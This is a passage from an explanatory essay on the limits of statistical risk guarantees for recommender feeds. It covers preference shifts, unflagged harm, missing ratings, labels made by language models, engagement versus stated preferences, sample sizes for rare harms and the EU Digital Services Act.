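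In simulations with L up to 0.7, the sample size needed to bring the excess error below two percentage points was about 107/(1 − L)² + 97, in line with the theory. In a test on credit data with simulated reactions, calibration on old data fell well below its 90% target as the reactions became stronger. The new method stayed close to 90% but gave wider intervals.

Neither paper tested a recommender, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of either kind of sensitivity for one in use. A service could get a partial answer by randomly giving two groups different filters for several months, then briefly showing both groups the same lists. If the settings differ by 0.1 and the flagged shares then differ by 0.02, γ is at least 0.2, though it could be higher between other settings. A small trial would also miss effects that appear only when everyone has the new filter, such as creators changing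 the videos they make.

### When recommendations change what people want

Users may also come to want what the recommender shows them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied this with simulated users, whose true preferences the experimenters could observe. These users gradually moved towards preferences they expected the feed to satisfy. By design, users with certain preferences were more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving others towards those preferences.

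One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. A third also used reinforcement learning, but its objective gave equal weight to how well its recommendations suited users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
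|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with all three measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender had the highest engagement because it had moved users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The third did much better on the other two measures and somewhat worse on engagement, as expected from its objective.

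Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to predict preference changes using only the lists users saw and the items they chose, data a real service would have. When they used it to compare reinforcement learning with and without the extra measures, its scores were sometimes far from the true ones but ranked the recommenders correctly. A service might therefore be able to screen a new recommender before release. But they had designed the simulation so that changing preferences would benefit the recommender, and they noted in 2022 that nobody had measured how much unwanted influence occurs in practice.

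In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) model how recommendations affect people's tendency to consume harmful content. They identify conditions under which users' interests settle into an equilibrium, then look for the recommender with the best balance of clicks and harm there. In simulations that started from real film data, their recommenders did better than the alternatives on both. Their method compares possible equilibria, which a coverage guarantee doesn't do because it takes the equilibrium as given.

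### How a limit can hold while exposure rises

Suppose a service limits flagged videos to 1% of each list on average. At first, users flag 10% of the violent videos they see and nothing else, so violent videos can make up 10% of a list on average. As users get used to these videos, they flag a smaller share of them, so the filter can show more and still meet the 1% limit.

Suppose that when violent videos make up a share v of the list, the probability that a user flags one eventually falls to 10%/(1 + 5v). Each time users adjust, the service recalibrates by relaxing the filter until the flagged share is back at 1%.

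| Recalibration | Violent share of list | Flagged share at first | Flagged share after users adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.0% | 0.67% |
| 2 | 15% | 1.0% | 0.86% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 1.0% | 0.93% |
| Equilibrium | 20% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The limit holds throughout, but the average number of violent videos in a list of 20 doubles from two to four. Performative Risk Control would not prevent this, because its allowance covers reactions that increase the measured loss, and here the reaction reduces it.

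Each increase in exposure is half the previous one, so exposure levels off. If people got used to the videos twice as readily, with 10v in place of 5v in the formula, every recalibration would add another ten percentage points until the list contained only violent videos, even though the flagged share would never exceed 1%.

The same records could also result if the users who object most leave and nobody changes their mind. Suppose 10% of users flag half the violent videos they see, and everyone else flags about 5.6%, which gives the same overall average of 10%. If the first group leaves the service, the filter can let the violent share rise to 18% without breaking the limit.

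A guarantee at equilibrium doesn't show that the equilibrium is good for users. Retraining alone won't lead to a better one, since a stable model is only the best fit to the data it produces. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that another model might have a lower loss once its effects on the data are included. Even that model could be bad for people if the loss counts only flags.

One safeguard is to judge new lists by users' original reactions as well as their current ones, as Carroll and colleagues do with preferences. At the original flag rate, 20% × 10% = 2% of the list at equilibrium would be flagged, twice the limit. The service could estimate this from new users, if they resemble earlier users when they joined, or it could limit the violent share directly.

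A strict limit based on original reactions would also block changes that people welcome, such as learning to enjoy horror films. Carroll and colleagues don't want recommenders to keep preferences fixed. They treat a large departure from their baselines as a reason to investigate.

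## Whether the recorded signal stands for what happens to the user

In the last example, the number of violent videos doubled, but users still flagged at most 1% of each list on average because they had got used to the videos. The guarantee limits the expected value of a label, which can differ from what happens to users even on the first day, because people don't label everything that affects them. On Kuaishou, about 71% of users flagged nothing in a month. They may have seen nothing they objected to, or they may never use the flag button.

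### Harm that nobody flags

Suppose reviewers could check every item in a list and say correctly whether it harmed the user. The harmful items with flags can't outnumber all the items with flags, so for each list,

harmful share ≤ flagged share + share that is harmful and unflagged.

If a guarantee keeps the expected flagged share at or below α, averaging over new lists gives

expected harmful share ≤ α + expected share that is harmful and unflagged.

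Calibrating on flags limits only the share of items that users flag. Suppose a service promises that this share will be at most 1%. If 10% of the items it shows are harmful, and users flag one in ten of those and nothing else, the flagged share is exactly 1%. The service keeps its promise, yet an average list of 20 items contains two harmful ones. Harmful items that go unflagged make up 9% of all items shown, nine times the promised limit.

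The inequality can also overstate the harm, because users sometimes flag harmless items. If half of the flags in this example were on harmless items, and users still flagged one harmful item in ten, only 5% of items would be harmful. In general, the share of items that are harmful equals the share that are flagged, times the fraction of flags that are correct, divided by the fraction of harmful items that users flag.

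Filtering changes these two fractions, so a service can't measure them once and then use them to convert every flagged share into a harmful share. Suppose 2% of items show graphic violence, which users flag half the time, and 8% promote crash diets, which users flag one time in 40. The flagged share is 1.2%, the harmful share is 10%, and users flag 12% of harmful items. A filter that learns from flags then replaces all the violent items with harmless ones. The flagged share falls to 0.2%, a drop of more than 80%, while the harmful share falls only to 8%. If the service still assumed that users flag 12% of harmful items, it would estimate that 1.7% of items were harmful.

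The service therefore has to check the lists it shows after filtering. It could take one random item from each of 5,000 lists and ask reviewers which ones are harmful. If 0.5% are harmful and unflagged, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of about 2.2% for the second term, with 95% confidence. Reviewing 5,000 items is a modest amount of work for a large service, but the result is only as reliable as the reviewers' judgement.

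### Ratings that nobody gave

An audit of this kind covers items the service showed. Labels for other items are scarce, because most labels come from items the old system showed and users chose to rate. The MovieLens 100K data used by Liang and colleagues covers 943 users and 1,682 films, and about 94% of the possible ratings are missing. A threshold calibrated on the other 6% may not work for the missing ratings, which are the ones a recommender has to predict.

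*Conformalized matrix completion* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2023) adapts conformal prediction to the problem of predicting missing ratings. It treats the ratings as a table with a row for each user and a column for each film. Every cell has a fixed value, whether or not the service knows it, and the only random element is which cells the service sees.

1. Split the observed ratings at random into a training set and a calibration set.
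2. Use the training set to fit any model that predicts ratings, and to estimate each rating's probability p of being observed.
3. For each calibration rating, divide the size of the prediction error by an estimate of how uncertain that prediction was.
4. Give each of these errors a weight of (1 − p)/p, and find the threshold that covers a share 1 − α of the total weight, after adding some weight for the unknown new rating.
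5. Turn the threshold into an interval around each missing rating's prediction.

The weights make the observed ratings resemble the missing ones, much like the likelihood ratios used for changed inputs. Suppose a table has 1,000 ratings of popular films, each with a 50% chance of being observed, and 1,000 ratings of obscure films, each with a 5% chance. On average, the service observes 500 popular and 50 obscure ratings and is missing 500 and 950. Each observed rating gets a weight of 1 if the film is popular and 19 if it is obscure, so the total weights are 500 and 950, which match the numbers of missing ratings. If the intervals fail for 5% of popular and 25% of obscure ratings, the error rate is about 7% among observed ratings but 18% among missing ones. Weighted calibration would account for the higher rate by widening the intervals.

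If the service knows each rating's probability of being observed, the intervals cover at least a share 1 − α of the missing ratings in expectation. If it estimates these probabilities, the guaranteed share falls by at most the expected total variation distance between the true and estimated weights. Gui and colleagues bound this loss for two models of how ratings come to be observed. In the simpler model, the log-odds of observing a rating are the sum of a number for the user and a number for the film, and the loss is at most of the order of √(ln(L)/S), where L and S are the larger and smaller of the numbers of users and films. Ignoring an unspecified constant, this bound is about 0.09 for a table the size of MovieLens 100K, and the bound for the more flexible model is about 0.18. Such losses would be serious for a coverage target of 90%, though the bounds shrink for larger tables.

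The experiments used simulated tables and the daily sales of 1,115 drug stores, and the researchers chose which entries to hide. On the sales data, coverage stayed near its 90% target, while a method that relied on a statistical model of the table fell to 75% when that model was too complex. In one simulation, the entries least likely to be observed were also the hardest to predict. Coverage then fell slightly below the target when the method used estimated probabilities of observation, but not when it used the true ones. A recommender may well face this situation, since it has the least data on the films and users it predicts worst.

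### What the correction has to assume

Every rating must have some chance of being observed, and a very small chance can make the intervals too wide to be useful. To save computation, Gui and colleagues use one threshold for the whole table, and the total weight includes that of the missing rating least likely to be observed. Suppose one missing rating in the earlier example had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being observed. Its weight would be 9,999, compared with 1,450 for all the observed ratings together. Because it would make up 87% of the total, every interval would be infinitely wide at any ordinary error rate.

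A separate threshold for each rating would confine the problem to that one rating but wouldn't solve it. Liang and colleagues allow a rating to have no chance of being observed, but their formula then gives it an interval that covers every possible value. This is the right answer, because a service has no evidence about how people respond to films it would never show them. The service can get some evidence by showing a few items at random, and it would then also know the probability of showing each item.

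The harder problem is that people's opinions affect which items they rate. In principle, the method can handle this, because each rating can have its own probability of being recorded. But the service has to estimate those probabilities from the pattern of who rated what, and it has no record of the opinions people didn't share.

Suppose 1,000 users watch the same film and half like it. Those who like it rate it 20% of the time, and the others 2% of the time. The service receives 100 good ratings and 10 bad ones, and 400 good and 490 bad ratings are missing. If nothing else distinguishes these users, the service will give them all the same estimated probability of rating, and therefore the same weight. An interval that contains only good ratings would cover 91% of the calibration data but only 45% of the missing ratings.

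The estimates may capture part of this effect. Someone who loves horror films will probably rate many of them, so the pattern of ratings contains some information about taste. It is hard to test how much of the effect the estimates capture. Liang and colleagues point out that they couldn't measure coverage on the missing MovieLens ratings, because nobody knows the true values. When they instead held out 20% of the observed ratings, joint coverage came close to its 90% target. But users had chosen to give all of those ratings, so the test can't detect an error that affects only people who didn't give one.

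Even a perfect correction would not guarantee coverage for the items a recommender shows. The guarantee of Gui and colleagues averages over all missing ratings, but a recommender shows the items with the highest predictions, which are more likely than others to be overestimates. With 1,000 missing ratings and 90% coverage, 100 intervals may miss the true rating, and all the items in a list of 20 could be among those 100.

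### Labels made by a language model

A language model could supply the missing labels if people won't. GenCAR, Wang and colleagues' method for recommending in changed environments, uses one this way, and its guarantee includes an explicit term for the gap between the model's labels and the truth.

A language model first rates, from 0 to 1, how well an item suits a user in the new environment. The method labels the user-item pair "aligned" if the rating is at least 0.85 and "misaligned" otherwise. A smaller model learns to predict these labels, so the service doesn't have to run the language model each time someone opens the app.

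The method then calculates a conformal p-value for each candidate pair by comparing it with calibration pairs labelled as misaligned, which come from users excluded from the smaller model's training. The p-value is the share of these pairs, counting the candidate, that the smaller model scores at least as highly as the candidate. If 2 of 99 misaligned pairs score at least as highly, counting the candidate makes the p-value 3/100. A low p-value means that misaligned pairs rarely score as highly as the candidate.

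GenCAR chooses which pairs to show using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit false discoveries. The procedure sorts the N p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/N, and keeps the k pairs with the smallest p-values. With p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.70 and α = 0.2, the cutoffs are 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.20, so it keeps the first three pairs. Roughly, at most αk misaligned pairs should have p-values below the final cutoff, so they should make up at most a share α of the k pairs kept.

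Wang and colleagues prove that the expected share of selected pairs labelled as misaligned is at most α. The proof requires the misaligned calibration pairs to be exchangeable with the misaligned candidates in the new environment, and it requires a form of positive dependence between the p-values. Without that dependence, the service must divide α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is about 14 for the largest dataset in their experiments. The limit applies to the average over all users in a batch.

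They tested the selection on five datasets with a limit of 30%.

| Dataset | Candidate pairs | Pairs selected | Share labelled misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 1,376 | 16 | 18.8% |
| MovieLens 100K | 16,614 | 241 | 19.5% |
| MovieLens 1M | 172,586 | 3,891 | 8.9% |
| Amazon Beauty | 21,840 | 1,487 | 5.4% |
| Amazon Book | 559,658 | 7,665 | 4.8% |

The share stayed below the limit every time, although the Coat result rests on only three misaligned pairs out of 16. The method kept only 1% to 7% of the candidates.

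A further test on Amazon Book shows how much the result depends on exchangeability. With a stricter limit of 10%, 26.5% of the selected pairs had misaligned labels, which is oddly much higher than the 4.8% under the looser limit. Calibrating popular and obscure books separately reduced the figure to 1.2%. This suggests that misaligned popular books and misaligned obscure books get very different scores, so neither group can be used to calibrate for the other.

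### The error that GenCAR names but does not measure

All these figures compare the selected pairs with the language model's own labels. Wang and colleagues distinguish the labels from what they call causal alignment. A pair is causally aligned if the user would be likely enough to choose the item in the new environment, given that their stable preferences haven't changed. Nobody can observe this directly. One of their corollaries states that

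expected share causally misaligned ≤ α + expected share that is causally misaligned but not labelled so.

This is the inequality for unflagged harm, with the language model in place of the flag button. The last term is zero if the language model labels every misaligned pair as misaligned. If the misaligned pairs it misses make up 20% of the selected pairs, a limit of 30% on the share labeled misaligned becomes a limit of 50% on the share that is actually misaligned.

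Wang and colleagues report no estimate of this term, so their experiments don't establish a limit on causal misalignment. When they tested their ranking model against people's recorded choices, it placed between 11% and 44% more of the held-out items in its top ten than the same model without the language model's training data. But that test used the full top ten before the selection step, so it provides little evidence about errors among the selected pairs.

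The paper also lists 25 books that the language model rated for five users. Only one appears in the held-out records of the user it was rated for, and another, *A Simple Plan*, was already in its user's history. The other books may have been good suggestions, since people leave no record of books they never came across. Estimating the missing term would require asking users about a random sample of the pairs that GenCAR selects.

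Causal alignment concerns preferences. A crash-diet video might match someone's stable preferences and still harm them, so a limit on harm would need an additional term to account for items that are aligned but harmful.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

Most recommenders learn from engagement, which is far more plentiful than flags or ratings. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested how well engagement matches what users say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about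 all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Participants rated the engagement-ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones. They rated the engagement-ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political ones. Yet Twitter had found in internal experiments that the engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. A guarantee that measured quality by time spent would favour this ranking, even for the political tweets that people valued less.

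The engagement ranking also selected angrier and more hostile tweets. Expressed anger was 0.47 standard deviations higher overall and 0.75 higher among political tweets. Hostility towards the reader's political opponents was 0.24 higher, and readers felt 0.17 worse about those opponents after reading. The difference between political and other tweets matters for calibration because a signal can agree with users' wishes on average but go against them for one kind of content, and a filter or ranking model may select that kind.

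The study's participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Answering questions about 20 tweets in a row is also unlike normal scrolling. But the design separates the effect of the ranking from people's choice of whom to follow, which many earlier studies didn't do.

One explanation for the gap is that people choose sometimes on impulse and sometimes after reflection. Suppose a user spends 20 minutes on one feed and later considers 15 of them well spent. On another feed, the user spends 40 minutes and considers 10 well spent. The second feed doubles engagement but delivers less of what the user values. Time spent can't distinguish it from a feed that is twice as good, because the user kept scrolling on impulse. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan analyse this problem in theory and, according to Milli and colleagues, suggest ways for a platform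 to tell whether it is serving impulses too heavily and failing to provide what people value on reflection. Milli and colleagues also describe a method by Agarwal and colleagues based on when users return to the platform, on the view that returning is a more considered choice than continuing to scroll. That seems a better signal than time spent, although people can also return out of habit.

Stated preferences can also miss harm to the user. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets, about 20 in all, by whether the person wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one, mostly because it removed tweets from the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same. A feed that people like could therefore meet a limit on unwanted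 tweets and still make them think worse of each other. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply without adding more content from the reader's own side.

The study also offers some support for labels made by language models. When GPT-4 labelled the tweets' emotions, political leaning and hostility from the text alone, the results agreed qualitatively with those based on readers' judgements. But these labels describe the tweet, while GenCAR uses its language model to predict what a particular person would want, which is harder to infer from text.

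### Using a better label as the loss

The theorems allow better labels than flags, so a service could calibrate directly on survey answers, experts' judgements or later outcomes. Doing so would shrink or remove the error term in the inequality. This is a strong reply to the objection about flags, and it seems largely right for harms that people can recognise and report soon after seeing a list.

Guaranteeing a limit on an average across users takes a manageable sample. With 806 users, as in the Twitter study, and a limit of 10% on the average share of unwanted items, conformal risk control accepts a measured share of up to 9.9%. Learn then Test, using Hoeffding's inequality and a 10% failure probability, accepts at most 6.2%. For a limit of 1%, conformal risk control still works with 806 users, but the Hoeffding test needs more than 11,500, even if none of them reports an unwanted item.

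A service can ask each calibration user about one item picked at random from their list, instead of every item. The probability that this item is unwanted equals the unwanted share of the list, so the expected loss stays the same. The loss also remains monotone if the filter only replaces items in a fixed list with safe ones. A single question is less of a burden than a long questionnaire, so more users may answer it.

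Non-response is a bigger obstacle. Suppose 5% of users answer the survey, and at most 1% of the items they see are unwanted. If nothing is known about the other users, the share of unwanted items across all users could be as high as 95%. Even to guarantee a limit of 10%, the service would need answers from about 91% of users. It can instead weight the answers using each person's estimated chance of responding, but this brings back the problem with missing ratings, because people who dislike the service may be less willing to answer its surveys.

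Experts can judge any item, including those the service has never shown. However, each expert label costs more, and experts judge the content without seeing how it affects a particular person. A dieting video that an expert considers harmless might be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

### Outcomes that take months

Some of the most important outcomes, such as lasting distress or changed beliefs, may appear only after months of use. A service that updates its model every week will have replaced that model 26 times by the time a six-month outcome is known. If the distribution of losses moves by a total variation distance of up to 0.01 each month, a limit of 5% on the old data becomes 11% on the new data after six months.

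Short-term answers can't simply replace long-term ones. Milli and colleagues contrast their result on feelings towards political opponents with a 2023 study by Guess and colleagues of the ranking algorithms on Facebook and Instagram. That study measured users' general hostility towards the other party between two weeks and three months after the experiment began, and found no significant effect. The platforms and questions differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that a change in how people feel right after reading a post may not become a lasting change in attitude. Neither study captures any effect of a ranking on what people post.

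A long-term outcome also can't be traced to any one list. If someone who sees 100 lists a month reports feeling worse after six months, nobody can say which of the 600 lists were responsible. The natural data point for calibration is therefore one person's whole six months under one setting of the system.

Calibrating on how users feel months later requires an experiment. With flags on individual items, a service can use one record to calculate the loss under a stricter filter, by removing the items that the filter would have replaced. It can't calculate how someone would have felt after six months with a different feed, so to compare ten settings it would have to assign a separate random group to each one and wait. With 1,000 people per group, Hoeffding's inequality with a 10% failure probability gives a margin of 3.4 percentage points. The study would need 10,000 people for six months,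 and the service would have to keep each group's system unchanged throughout.

People also feel worse for reasons unrelated to the service. If 15% of users would report low mood after six months whatever they saw, no setting can reduce that rate to 5%, not even an empty feed. The service would have to limit the difference in the rate between users with the new system and a control group with the old one. In that difference, gains for some users offset losses for others. Qiao and colleagues count only losses, but doing so here would require each person's outcome under both systems, and each person experiences only one. If 15% report low mood in both groups, the new system may have affected nobody, or it may have harmed 15% of users and helped another 15%. A larger trial would not distinguish these cases.

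## What a guarantee can contribute to a safety claim

Suppose a platform tells a regulator that its feed exposes users to little harmful content. Nobody can check this claim until the platform specifies which users it means, what counts as harmful and how much is "little". A checkable version might cover adults in the EU who use version 12 of the feed in March. The platform could claim that, on average, trained reviewers would label at most 1% of the videos in a user's monthly feed as harmful. It could add that its calibration had at most a 5% chance of choosing a setting that breaks this limit.

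The table lists the parts of this claim that an assessor would have to check.

| Part | In the example | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults in the EU | Records of how the platform sampled its calibration users |
| Unit | One user's feed over a month | A decision about whom the limit should protect |
| Label | Reviewers' judgement that a video is harmful | Checks of the labels against what happens to users |
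| Loss | Share of the month's videos with that label | Evidence that harm depends on this share |
| Risk level | 1% | Mathematical proof, if the assumptions hold |
| Failure probability | 5% | Mathematical proof, if the assumptions hold |
| Period | March | Monitoring for outside changes |
| System version | Version 12 | Release records |
| Response to change | Users react to the new setting as they did during calibration | Trials of the new setting |

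If the calibration users are independent draws from the adults who will use version 12 in March, Learn then Test keeps the average loss at or below 1% with probability at least 95%. This guarantee doesn't show that 1% is low enough. The assessor needs separate evidence that the labels capture the harms that matter, that no group fares far worse than the average, and that the losses haven't changed since calibration.

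The 5% failure probability applies to each calibration. A platform that recalibrates every month with independent data has up to a 46% chance of breaking the limit at least once in a year. To keep the chance for the whole year at 5%, the platform can divide the failure probability for each calibration by 12. With 50,000 calibration users and Hoeffding's inequality, the safety margin then rises from 0.55 to 0.74 percentage points, so the measured share must be below 0.26% instead of 0.45%.

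### What a small percentage allows

The Kuaishou users studied by De Toni and colleagues watched an average of 7,417 videos in a month. A user who watches that many and flags 1% of them gets about 74 unwanted videos, or more than two a day. At the same rate, the median user would get about 46, and a user one standard deviation above the mean would get about 166. Across all 7,601 users, 1% of the 56 million recorded interactions is 560,000 unwanted videos. These users may not be typical, because they had all flagged at least one video.

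A platform might instead aim for one unwanted video a month for the average user. The limit would then be 1/7,417, or about 0.013%. Conformal risk control would need at least 7,416 calibration users to choose any setting other than its most cautious one. De Toni and colleagues had only 5,657 users in total in their experiment.

A limit can also be too loose to change anything. Without any new filter, about 96% of the users studied flagged less than 1% of what they watched. The average over users was therefore below 1% unless the other 4% flagged more than about 19% of their videos on average. A platform that announced a 1% limit might have met it without adding a filter. An assessor should ask for the flagged share with and without the filter, as well as the proven limit.

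A monthly percentage also doesn't show when the videos appear. Seventy-four unwanted videos may be a minor irritation at two or three a day, but in a single evening they would fill almost four lists of 20. The monthly share is 1% in both cases, so if the harm comes from repetition, the loss has to measure that.

### How many cases it takes to rule out a rare harm

Some harms are so serious that even one case in 10,000 is too many. Suppose assessors examine n independent cases and find no harm. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 0.05 when p is about 3/n, so they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n. Finding no harm in 3,000 cases gives a limit of about 1 in 1,000. A limit of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 cases with no harm.

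The sample must be larger if the assessors find any harm.

| Harmful cases found | 95% upper limit on the rate | Cases needed for a limit of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 474,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 775,000 |

These figures come from exact calculations for yes-or-no outcomes. Establishing a limit of 1 in 100,000 with Hoeffding's inequality would require about 15 billion harmless cases.

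Many videos from one user may provide no more evidence than a single video. If assessors take 100 videos from each of 3,000 users, and each user's feed contains the harm either throughout or not at all, finding no harm supports an upper limit on its rate no lower than 1 in 1,000.

Reviewers' mistakes matter more when harm is rare. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, a sample of 300,000 videos contains about three harmful ones. Reviewers who wrongly label 1 in 1,000 harmless videos as harmful would add about 300 false alarms. A second review of the flagged videos could remove the false alarms, but it wouldn't recover harmful videos that the first reviewers missed. If reviewers miss half of all harmful videos, finding none in 300,000 supports an upper limit of 2 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 100,000.

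Checking where harm is most likely will find more of it, but a large sample is still necessary. If a classifier marks 1% of videos as risky and the platform removes all of them, harm among the other 99% could still exceed the limit, and ruling that out takes almost 300,000 random checks.

Even a very low rate of harm can affect many people on a large service. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 users a month, a service with 45 million users could harm 450 people every month and still meet the limit.

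### Choices made after seeing the results

These calculations assume that the platform chose the label, the rule for setting the threshold and the test sample before it saw the results. Suppose a platform has 20 candidate labels for unwanted content, and the true risk is above the limit on every one. If each test has a 5% chance of passing by mistake and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The platform could report only a label that passed and describe that test accurately, but the stated failure probability of 5% would be too low.

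Choosing the sample afterwards has a similar effect. A team that draws a new sample after each failure has a 40% chance of getting at least one false pass in ten attempts. Dropping awkward cases can produce a false pass faster. Suppose 1,000 users flag 1.4% of their videos on average, and ten of them flag half of what they see. Without those ten, the average falls to 0.9%. The team may have a good reason to exclude them, such as suspecting that they are bots, but it should set the rule beforehand and apply the guarantee only to users the rule includes.

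Adding data after seeing the result can also weaken the guarantee. Suppose a team plans to label 300,000 cases, finds one harmful case, and then labels another 174,000, hoping to find no more and so meet the requirement for a single harmful case. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, allowing this extension raises the probability of a false pass from 5% to about 7.6%. A team that may want to add data needs a test designed for repeated checking, such as the betting method for monitoring risk.

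A platform can also change the limit. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that TikTok doesn't state how much repetitive content it tolerates, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". Updating a tolerance may be sensible, but a platform that can raise the limit after seeing the results can always set it high enough to pass.

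A team can still explore its data. It can try every label on one sample, choose one, and calibrate on a fresh sample. It can also list all the tests in advance and divide the failure probability among them, or test thresholds in a fixed order, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do. An outside auditor could make the result more convincing by holding the final test sample, but would have to limit the number of attempts.

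### Useful evidence or false confidence

Angelopoulos and colleagues argue that recommendations should come with transparent and reliable statistical assessments, and that strong guarantees are a prerequisite for using recommenders in safety-critical tasks such as medical diagnosis. There is a good case for this view, because outsiders can check a stated limit but not a general assurance of safety, and critics can dispute the limit's terms, such as the label or the 1%.

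The opposing worry is that the word "guaranteed" makes people trust a feed more than they should. An unweighted share of flagged videos counts a dull video the same as one that encourages self-harm. Weighting videos by severity helps, but if one self-harm video counts as much as 1,000 dull ones, a platform can still remove 1,000 dull videos and show one more self-harm video without changing the total. A separate limit on self-harm videos prevents this, but proving that a feed meets a strict limit takes a very large sample.

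Scam advertisements illustrate the danger, although they are not part of the recommended feed. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) describes preliminary findings that the European Commission announced in December. The Commission found that scam ads on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of impressions and exposed users to severe financial losses, and that Meta had not given users adequate tools to report the ads. If reporting an ad is difficult, a platform can easily meet a limit on reported ads. Even a true harm rate of 1 in 100,000 impressions would mean 10,000 harmful impressions per billion.

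The worry seems justified for harm that is rare, severe or cumulative, because a low average share is weak evidence that such harm is under control. That is a reason to describe the guarantee more carefully, since an assurance without numbers would give users even less evidence. The platform could publish the label and the number of unwanted videos that the limit allows, because people are less likely to misread "about 74 videos a month" than "1%".

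### Where the guarantee fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Companies in industries such as nuclear power and rail have long used safety cases. To make one, a company divides a main claim into narrower claims, gives evidence for each, and explains why together they establish the main claim.

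For a video feed, the main claim might be that the service doesn't expose adults to dangerous amounts of content about extreme dieting. The argument could rest on these narrower claims:

- Reviewers can identify the dieting videos that harm people. Clinical research and interviews with users could support this.
- Exposure below the chosen limit isn't dangerous. This needs evidence about how health changes with exposure.
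- The average share of these videos is at most 0.1%. A distribution-free guarantee could support this.
- People with eating disorders also see few of them. The platform could calibrate separately on a sample of these users, if it can recruit one.
- The limit still holds after release. The platform needs continuous monitoring and a plan for what to show users if the monitor raises an alarm.
- Users receive the same system that the team calibrated. Release records could show this.

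The guarantee supports the claim about the average share and perhaps the claim about people with eating disorders. Proving that the feed meets the chosen limit doesn't make the feed safe if the limit itself is dangerous.

This structure also shows where more work would help. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that reviewers miss an important kind of harmful video, and the guarantee has a failure probability of 5%. The chance that at least one of these problems occurs is then at most 25%, although this sum is rough because it adds an assessor's opinion to a frequency over calibration draws. Cutting the failure probability to 0.1% would need a larger sample or a stricter threshold and would lower the total only to 20.1%, so the platform would do better to improve the labels.

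### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks of this kind. Its strictest rules apply to services the Commission has designated for having more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The National Law Review reports in *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* that the Commission added three services in August 2026, bringing the total to 28. Those three have until January 2027 to comply.

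Article 34 requires these services to assess systemic risks from their design, including their algorithms. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists these risks, which include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Under Article 35, services must reduce the risks with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. They must undergo independent audits under Article 37 and give researchers access to data under Article 40.

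A guarantee could help with all four duties, but it wouldn't satisfy any of them on its own. For the risk assessment, a platform can use labelled samples to estimate how often harmful content appears, but it needs other evidence of how badly that content affects people. To show that a filter is effective, the platform must compare exposure with and without it. The Act sets no numerical limit, so someone has to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

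An auditor could test a stated limit on a fresh random sample, and so could researchers if they had the data. De Toni and colleagues suggest using Article 40 to test their method on more platforms, because KuaiRand is the only public dataset they know of with such detailed negative feedback. Three of the paper's six authors work at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, although they state that their views are not the Commission's official position. The Commission's enforcement also covers researchers' access, and in October 2025 it issued preliminary findings on access to TikTok's public data, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*.

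The platforms' annual reports could provide much better evidence. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) point out that the risk assessments and audits measure companies against the systemic risks named in the Act and don't address whether companies keep users safe. TikTok, for example, reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether that was all the AI-generated content on the platform, and without a total nobody can calculate what share TikTok missed. Companies had not published all the 2026 documents by 1 December.

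Auditors can reject a platform's reasoning. Pornhub refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that verification would push people to less safe alternatives and create privacy risks for adults. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, disagreed and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million in May 2026 for a poor risk assessment. The Commission later made preliminary findings about Temu's safeguards, which involve the same parts of a claim that an assessor would check for a recommender. According to these findings, Temu's moderation focused more on the information in product listings than on whether the products were safe, which is a problem with the label. Temu sanctioned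 individual stores, so a trader who ran several could keep selling through the others, which is a problem with the unit. Inspections also failed to keep pace with the growing number of listings.

### Commission action on recommender design

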